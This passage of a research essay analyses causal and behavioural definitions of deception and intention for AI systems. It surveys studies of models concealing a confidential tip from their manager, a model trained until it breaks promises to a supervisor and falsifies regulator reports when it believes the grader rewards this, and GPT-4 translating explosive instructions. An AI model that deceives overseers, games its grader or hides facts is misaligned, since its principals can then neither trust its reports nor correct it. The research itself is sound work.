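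However, the 2023 definition also covers cases in which S has no effect on the belief. Suppose a customer thinks that a gold-plated watch is solid gold. She would pay up to 100 for a solid one and 30 for a plated one. The dealer, who paid 20 for it and knows that it is plated, cuts the price from 120 to 80, and she buys it. He earns 60, but if she had been certain to buy it at the old price, he would have kept that price and earned 100, so he intentionally causes her to buy it. She has a false belief that he does not share. He therefore deceives her according to the definition, and would do so even if he had told her the truth and she had refused to believe him.

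An innocent misunderstanding can also meet the definition. In an example from the encyclopedia, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but he thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Suppose she told him because she wanted him to come, and he comes only because of his mistake. She intentionally causes his decision, and he has a false belief that she does not share. Requiring intention does not rule out this case, although *Ethical Implications* holds that it rules out accidental misleading.

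Both cases satisfy the 2023 definition because it requires S to intend T's decision but not T's false belief. On the traditional philosophical definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Some philosophers also require the deceiver to work through evidence, so implanting a belief by brain surgery would not count. The 2023 definition does not restrict how the false belief is caused. Its focus on decisions is understandable, because if a belief is only a pattern of action, there is little else for S to intend.

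One repair would be to give T's belief its own variable, between S's act and T's decision, and to require that S intentionally cause that variable's value. The weak S would still be a deceiver, because guaranteeing that T thinks S is strong would raise the honest policy's payoff to 3.0. The dealer would not be a deceiver, because his customer already has the belief, and guaranteeing it would not make the customer buy the watch at 120. Steffi would not be one either, because Paul's mistake does not occur in her model of the world. But the modeller would then need to know what S thinks about T's mind, and the behavioural notion of belief was attractive because it avoided such questions.

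### Indifference to the truth

The behavioural test for belief also complicates the condition that S not believe the statement. A signaller that always defends never responds to its own type, so by this test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, although it has observed that it is weak. Sahbane and colleagues write that S does not believe that it is weak, but the definition needs S not to believe that it is strong. Both are true because S's behaviour does not depend on its type, regardless of what S knows.

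So "does not believe" also covers indifference, which some philosophers would welcome. In another case from the encyclopedia, Michael has no belief about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Thomas Carson's definition requires only that the deceiver not believe the statement, so Michael counts as deceiving her. The encyclopedia does not present the case as decisive.

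The behavioural version counts as deception some cases that Carson's does not. Suppose Michael sincerely but wrongly thinks the bridge is safe, but would have told Gertrude so in any case because he wants her company on the other side. What he tells her does not depend on the state of the bridge, so he counts as not believing that it is safe, and his honest error counts as deception. His other behaviour could show that he does believe it, for example if he crosses the bridge himself and would stay off one that he saw to be dangerous. A model with a single decision cannot include that evidence.

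*Ethical Implications* creates the opposite problem by adding a requirement, in its version for algorithms, that the deceiver would behave differently if the statement were true. A strong S defends just as a weak one does, so on this reading the war game contains no deception.

### Definitions without intention

Other researchers leave intention out. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adapts a definition from research on animal signals, in which a signal is deceptive if the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if something false were true. The 2021 paper extends this to withholding a signal, and classes a false signal as a mistake rather than deception if it doesn't benefit the AI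 system. One can measure the benefit by the system's training objective, for instance as higher reward.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) develops this approach. It classes a signal as deceptive if:

- the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain;
- the action is rational, given what the receiver believes;
- that belief conflicts with the signaller's own belief, whether or not it is false.

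The last condition has the odd result that S can deceive T by telling the truth. Suppose S wrongly believes that a bridge is dangerous, tells T that it is safe, and profits when T pays the toll and crosses. This is deception under the survey's definition but only a failed attempt under the 2023 definition, because T's belief is true. The condition also requires someone to determine what the signaller believes, so the survey's definition still depends on mental states.

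On their own, these conditions could cover lucky errors, such as a chatbot inventing a reference that happens to impress a user. The survey excludes these by looking for signs of strategy. The signal should become more likely as it becomes more useful to the signaller, recur in similar contexts, and measurably affect what the receiver believes and does. The survey separates deception from "bullshit", or talk that is indifferent to the truth, in much the same way. But checking whether a signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful is close to the counterfactual test for intention. Under that test, the chatbot invents references to get high ratings if it would stop inventing them once high ratings were guaranteed.

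Auditors gain most from dropping intention from the definition of deception. *ASSERT* (2026), an auditing method, calls restricting deception to intentional falsehoods "unusable" because a transcript does not identify intent. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, judges whether a message materially misleads the user about the task, the agent's actions or their outcome. It still relies on judgments about what the model knew, because it excuses a model that relied on a corrupted tool result it had no reason to suspect, and it counts an omission as concealment only if the model knew the missing fact.

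Another approach is to ask the agent. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) asked agents after each interaction whether they had made statements they believed were false at the time. It treats the false claims that an agent admits it disbelieved as a lower bound on deliberate deception, and the remaining false claims as an upper bound on hallucination. Both bounds fail if agents sometimes say they lied when they were mistaken.

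The intentional definition requires more, but it also explains the behaviour, which matters for prediction as well as blame. For example, one agent might mislead customers because it keeps its answers short, and another might do so to make them buy. If the developer adds the missing details to a standard reply, the first agent should stop misleading customers, but the second still has a reason to find another way to mislead them.

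### Reflexes, role-play and altered beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is hard to establish whether intentions and beliefs explain an AI system's behaviour. The three Google DeepMind researchers focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a detector for it requires examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest. The paper argues that researchers lack such examples because simpler behaviour can look like strategic deception.

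Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a conditioned reflex. A dog learns that whining at the door gets it into the garden, and its owner wrongly thinks it needs the toilet. Smith and colleagues suggest checking whether the dog keeps whining when the owner clearly doesn't believe it. If it does, it has probably learned a routine and is not thinking about the owner's beliefs. They suspect the same of a language model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice.

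The causal definition can rule out the language model as a deceiver, but not the dog. The model would presumably keep giving Alice wrong answers even if her decisions were already settled, so it does not give them to influence her decisions. The dog would not whine if the door were sure to open. It intentionally causes its owner's decision, the owner has a false belief, and the dog does not act as though it needs the toilet. It therefore counts as a deceiver, like a poker player who bluffs. Giving the owner's belief its own variable could distinguish the dog from the player, because in the dog's model of the world, whining may lead directly to an open door.

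The model may also be role-playing. A prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the facility was secure, but it also described itself snapping to attention and locking eyes with him, so it may have been writing fiction. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely in real use, and the newer and larger ones mostly described them as unconvincing. If T is the President, he has a false belief and the model may be deceiving him. If T is the person who typed the prompt, T knows that there is no facility, and the model deceives nobody. The definition gives a clear answer in each case, but it can't be used to determine which of the two the model is trying to influence.

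A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to make it drop the claim. With the MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's beliefs about its identity, in which case Gemini was not deceiving anyone. In principle the behavioural test can detect this, because an agent that believes a statement would act differently if it observed that the statement was false. But in a conversation, the model and the user usually see the evidence at the same time. Gemini did give up the claim when shown convincing proof that it could not be Qwen, but a liar would also give up on seeing that the user knew the truth. Telling the two apart requires varying what the user knows separately from what the model knows. *From Deceptive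 Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports experiments on concealment that do this.

Smith and colleagues trace these difficulties to the general problem of inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour. An observer who knows what an agent wants can often infer its beliefs from its actions. For animals, food, safety and mating are reasonable guesses. With language models, both goals and beliefs are uncertain, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. The causal definition does not remove this uncertainty, because it takes the agent's utility and its model of the world as inputs.

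### Agents with different pictures of the game

In the role-play case, the model and the user may disagree about their situation. The causal games behind the 2023 definition cannot represent this, because they assume that every agent correctly understands the game and the others' beliefs. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) drop that assumption in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*. MAIDs, or multi-agent influence diagrams, are graphs of chance events, decisions and utilities. In the paper's extension of them, each agent has its own model of the game, including its beliefs about the other agents' models.

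In their example, an AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low ones otherwise. It reports its capabilities, and a human decides whether to deploy it. Deployment is worth 1 to the system and rejection −1. The human can see its true capabilities and is testing its honesty, so deploying an honest system is worth 1 to her and deploying a dishonest one −5. The system wrongly believes that she cannot see its capabilities and is testing whether they are dangerous. In the game it imagines, always reporting low capabilities is worth 1 to the system and honesty is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In the real game, honesty is worth 1 and always reporting low capabilities is worth 0.8, because she rejects the system whenever it hides high capabilities.

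This outcome is not an equilibrium of either game. Foxabbott and colleagues derive it by working up through a finite hierarchy of beliefs. They start with the system's assumption that the human expects honest reports and compute her best response in the imagined game. They then compute the system's best response to that, and finally the real human's best response to the system.

Under the definition of deception, a highly capable system deceives the human in the imagined game, because it reports low capabilities to influence her decision and she believes the report. In the real game she has seen the truth and has no false belief, so the system only attempts to deceive her. If the system and the human had shared a correct model, the system would have known that the report could not fool her. The framework can therefore represent a deceiver that misjudges its target, or a role-playing model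 that thinks its reader knows it is role-playing. But to apply the framework to a real system, the modeller must already know which game the system believes it is playing.

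## Can intention be read off the behaviour of trained systems?

Nobody can directly observe a trained system's utility or its model of the world, so Ward and colleagues add a version of their definition that requires knowing neither. To find out whether an agent acts for the sake of an outcome, one guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy.

### The behavioural test

The test treats an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every version of its environment, including versions changed by an intervention. Let π be its policy in the unaltered environment. Suppose we choose a set of variables Y that includes O and, for each one, a set of settings, with e among those for O. We then guarantee that each variable, in its chosen settings, takes the value it would have under π. The agent behaviourally intends to cause the outcome of O in setting e if, for some such choice,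 this guarantee leads it to adopt a policy other than π. As before, no smaller set may do. The model now represents the actual environment rather than the agent's beliefs about it.

An observer could see that Bob leaves his garage alone when the insurance payout is coming anyway, without knowing what he thinks the garage is worth. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the subjective definition for any agent that meets two assumptions:

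1. Under every intervention, the agent's policy maximises its expected utility.
2. The agent follows π instead of an alternative only if π is strictly better.

The proof starts from the fact that guaranteeing the results of π makes no difference to an agent that follows π, so π keeps its value. If the agent switches to π′, the first assumption implies that π′ is now worth at least as much as π, which is the subjective inequality. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds. If π′ is now worth more than π, an optimal agent has to switch. If the two are worth the same, the second assumption rules out staying with π, so the agent still switches.

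Trained systems meet these assumptions approximately at best. In the recommender example, every policy has a value of 1 once viewers are certain to watch. A system could keep showing addictive videos without doing any worse, so training would not discourage this. An observer would then see no change in behaviour and wrongly conclude that the system did not act to make people watch. The first assumption is also hard to meet, because training covers a limited range of situations, which may not include environments where the outcome is guaranteed.

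Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was close enough to optimal for the equivalence theorem to apply, because it adapted to its prompts and handled tasks as different as programming and translation. They also cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which implies that an agent that adapts nearly optimally to interventions must encode an approximately correct causal model of its environment. However, the equivalence theorem covers only exact optimality, so its extension to GPT-4 is plausible but unproven.

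### A game agent and a chatbot

The paper's first demonstration uses agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character collects a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained on this version learn to run to the end, and they still do so when researchers put the coin in front of them. Ward and colleagues conclude that these agents did not intend to get the coin, but that agents trained with coins in varied places did, because those agents stop heading for the end when a coin is in front of them.

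One could instead look at how training shaped the agent. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* suggests that an agent might count as wanting an outcome if training rewarded that outcome, and as acting on a belief about how to get it if training reinforced the acts that made it more likely. By that standard, the first agent intends to get the coin it ignores, since training reinforced running right because doing so led to coins. The 2025 paper also raises the possibility that this stretches the notion of belief too far. The behavioural test better predicts what the agent will do next.

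The test still doesn't rule out that the first agent intended to get the coin. Louis left home even when one death was guaranteed, because he wanted two, and an agent with several reasons for running right might likewise keep running when a coin is placed within reach. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to check every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which is infeasible. Their result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. Placing a coin within reach also doesn't quite guarantee that the agent gets it.

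In a test of GPT-4, the intervention was a sentence added to the prompt. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it told him to chew the aspirin. This is evidence that GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get him to call for help.

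In another test, the prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if he had suggested an apple, so it intended him to say "banana" but not "apple". When the prompt added that he would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered him towards "monkey" and, once he had said it, towards "banana", treating the first word as a means to the second.

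These are early demonstrations with one printed reply per prompt. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) later turned the method into benchmarks and reported that language models can show consistent intentions. Larger samples matter because a language model assigns probabilities to many replies and usually draws one at random, so the same policy can produce different replies. Shkolnikov put counting questions about an equipment log to two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and measured which answer each model favoured before sampling. When the sampling rule allowed false answers, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the model favoured the true answer.

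### The translation request

Ward and colleagues also report a case that poses a problem for the test. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach him to make explosives.

They offer two readings. On the first, GPT-4 did not recognise what the instructions were for until the user named C-4. Like Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, it lacked the relevant knowledge, so it did not intend to teach anyone to make explosives. On the second, it knew all along, but the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between its trained goals of being helpful and being harmless. In that case, they think, the teaching may have been intentional.

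The second reading seems doubtful. If GPT-4 translated the text in order to be helpful, it acted so that the user would have a translation. What he learned from it could still be a side effect, like the deaths on the bombed plane. It would also help to run a control prompt in which the user names C-4 but says he does not know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused this request too, the name caused the refusal, and guaranteeing the user's knowledge played no part. This would rebut the naive charge against GPT-4 but would not decide between the two readings, since both predict a refusal.

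The case illustrates two general problems. First, an intervention in a causal model fixes one variable and leaves the rest of the model alone, whereas a sentence in a prompt is evidence that the system may disbelieve or use to infer other things. Even saying that an ambulance is coming suggests that the user has already spoken to someone who could advise him. Second, the observer and the system may have different causal models. Ward and colleagues state that their method assumes a shared model. A partial remedy is to vary the wording and include guarantees that should make no difference, as they did with the apple.

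### Thermostats

Another objection is that the test ascribes intentions to anything that adapts. A thermostat turns the heating off if the room is already warm, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, but reply that the better a system can be modelled as maximising utility, the more appropriate it is to ascribe intention to it.

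This reply partly succeeds. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, it turns the heating off in a cold room, which a system that was optimal at warming rooms would not do. The theorem therefore does not justify saying that the thermostat intends a warm room. But the thermostat may be optimal at keeping its own sensor at 20 degrees, and then the theorem does apply. Anyone who finds it absurd to say that a thermostat intends this needs a further condition on what counts as an agent, which the causal definition does not supply.

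### Intention without utility

In *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (2024), Compagno objects that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner presuppose that people maximise utility, and so explain actions by what would have been rational. He prefers the approach of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) starts from what people actually do. He argues that one can judge whether a choice was good only after finding the person's real reasons for it.

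Compagno's own test is nevertheless close to behavioural intention. To test whether people light fires for heat, he would check whether they still light them when the room is already warm. He would then vary the daylight to check that they are not lighting fires to see by. Compagno and Zennaro formalize this with two linked copies of a causal model. One copy represents what would happen if the agent left the system alone, and the agent's action in the other copy depends on the result. For example, someone turns on the heater if the room would otherwise be cold. The formalization does not require this dependence to be optimal or the agent to be rational.

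The behavioural definition doesn't mention utility, so its wording avoids Compagno's objection. But the theorem that the paper uses to justify treating a change in behaviour as evidence of subjective intention does depend on utility. A man who lights the fire every evening for warmth might, from habit, light it even on hot days. The subjective definition can still imply that he lights it for the warmth, if his utilities are right, but the behavioural test and Compagno's test both imply that he does not. Compagno can accept this because he regards intention as a way of describing behaviour, not as a hidden cause in the agent's head. Ward and colleagues would have to say that the man is less than optimal and that the test is unreliable for him.

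Giving up utility does not remove the other difficulties either. Compagno concedes that his models could make room temperature the intended effect of a thermostat, so the researcher must decide beforehand what counts as an action. Compagno and Zennaro also assume that the agent knows the true causal structure of the system it acts on, which excludes Louis. They expect to relax this assumption in later work.

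### The vocabulary of mind

Another worry is that the word "intention" will mislead people whatever the test shows. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. He recommended that people repeatedly remind themselves how the systems work. Ward and colleagues reply that a definition that can be tested through behaviour gives such words a precise use.

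In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan denies that he meant to reduce the systems to their mechanism and says he is interested in how people use words, or should use them. Stipulating a use for "intention" is one answer to that, but it does not prevent readers from importing the rest of the word's ordinary meaning. Someone who hears that GPT-4 "intended" to teach bomb-making will imagine more than a reply that changes when a sentence is added. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* mentions the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's solution for belief, a marked term, "belief*", that covers behaviour and cognition but implies nothing about conscious experience. "Intention*" would serve the same purpose, though the term is awkward.

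Shanahan also distinguishes a language model from the larger system that contains it, such as a chatbot. In the strict sense, a language model is a function from a sequence of text to probabilities for what comes next, and it does nothing by itself. If anything intended the user to say "banana", it was the chatbot together with the prompt that gave it the goal.

### Whose objective?

Shkolnikov pursues this last point with an experiment. Gemma and Qwen each played Alpha, an automated trading system that had received a confidential tip about a merger and traded on it. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asked questions such as whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. Before sampling an answer, Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the concealing answer over the truthful one.

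In one experiment, he varied whether Amy already knew about the tip, with no money at stake. In another, some prompts gave Alpha only its role. Others added the objective of preserving its gains and the condition that it would lose them if its report named a non-public source. The fullest prompts also supplied the tactic of crediting public analysis and leaving out the source. The table gives the rise in preference for concealment, in percentage points.

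| Change | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Amy does not already know | 33 | 13 |
| The same, for positively framed questions | 59 | 25 |
| The same, for negatively framed questions | 8 | 1 |
| Prompt adds the tactic to the objective | 48 | 24 |
| The same, after the model has reasoned | 36 | 29 |

The first row suggests that the models conceal the tip partly because concealment can work. But the size of the effect depends heavily on wording. Answering "no" conceals the tip when the question is framed positively, while "yes" conceals it when the question is framed negatively, for example by asking whether the merger was unknown to Alpha until the announcement. If the models had a settled aim of keeping Amy ignorant, the effect should not depend so much on which word conceals the tip.

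The experiment also differs from the behavioural test because Shkolnikov's prompt makes Amy's knowledge certain, whereas the test would guarantee that she stays ignorant whatever Alpha reports. In both cases, the report no longer affects what she knows. The results therefore bear on intention, but they fit the simple test of whether the agent would act if the act made no difference. A follow-up that also varied whether Amy would read the report came closer to guaranteeing her ignorance, but it was inconclusive.

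Shkolnikov argues that none of this reveals an objective of the model's own, because an objective that came entirely from outside would explain the same behaviour. The prompt supplied the role and sometimes the objective and the tactic, and the models could have learned the rest from their training data. He compares the model to a person who reads out a misleading script. Supplying the tactic had a large effect, which supports the comparison, since the objective and circumstances alone did not produce the same concealment. However, he did not preregister this experiment, and he accepts that models may be able to derive deceptive strategies.

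The causal definition takes a utility as given, so the model's objective need not be its own. A hired killer, for example, intends his victim's death even though the client supplied the motive. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit also allows the objective to come from outside, and he requires the system to have its own objective only for what he calls agency. The origin of an objective matters for deciding whom to blame and for predicting whether the behaviour will persist when the prompt changes.

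His results pose a more direct problem for the causal definition, which requires the behaviour to follow the objective, whoever supplied it. An optimal agent that wanted to keep its gains would not need to be told the tactic. Telling the models to maximise returns increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment preserved the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. If the models had been pursuing returns, the instruction should have reduced their preference for concealment when it forfeited the gains. But they did not reliably pass checks of whether they understood the payoffs, so they may have misunderstood the situation rather than ignored the objective.

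### Changing beliefs by training

Shkolnikov changed what the models believed about Amy by telling them in the prompt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed beliefs through training instead. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether models act to score well with the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, even against the wishes of users or developers. Their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes prompt-based tests as "bound to fail" as a reliable measurement. A model may disbelieve an odd claim about its grader, or recognise the claim as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

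Højmark and colleagues therefore trained models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that presented a false claim as fact. If the claim were in the prompt, the model could reason about why someone had put it there. Training changes the model before the conversation starts, so the task can stay the same word for word. The documents described what various parties wanted but never how an AI system behaved, so the model could not simply copy behaviour from them.

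Changing one belief was not enough, because models drew further conclusions from it. One model, which had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model with opposite pairs of beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the copies had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise.

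| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training. By the late stage of that run, whether the model kept its word depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

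This is better evidence about a model's reasons than a changed prompt, because the researchers set the relevant belief instead of guessing it. But the behavioural test for intention would make a high score certain whatever the model did, whereas this training only changed which act would earn one. Researchers could run that test by teaching a model that the grader passes every submission. If the late model then kept its promise, that would be evidence that it had been breaking the promise for the sake of the score.

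Training also changes the model, and Højmark and colleagues want to draw conclusions about the model as it was before. They did not broadly compare the two versions on unrelated tasks, and one result suggests side effects. In the early model, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both drew attention to honesty. A null result would also be hard to interpret, because the documents' concept of a grader might not match the model's, and models sometimes did not recall the new beliefs during a task. More capable models may eventually detect that someone has implanted a belief and hide how they would otherwise act.
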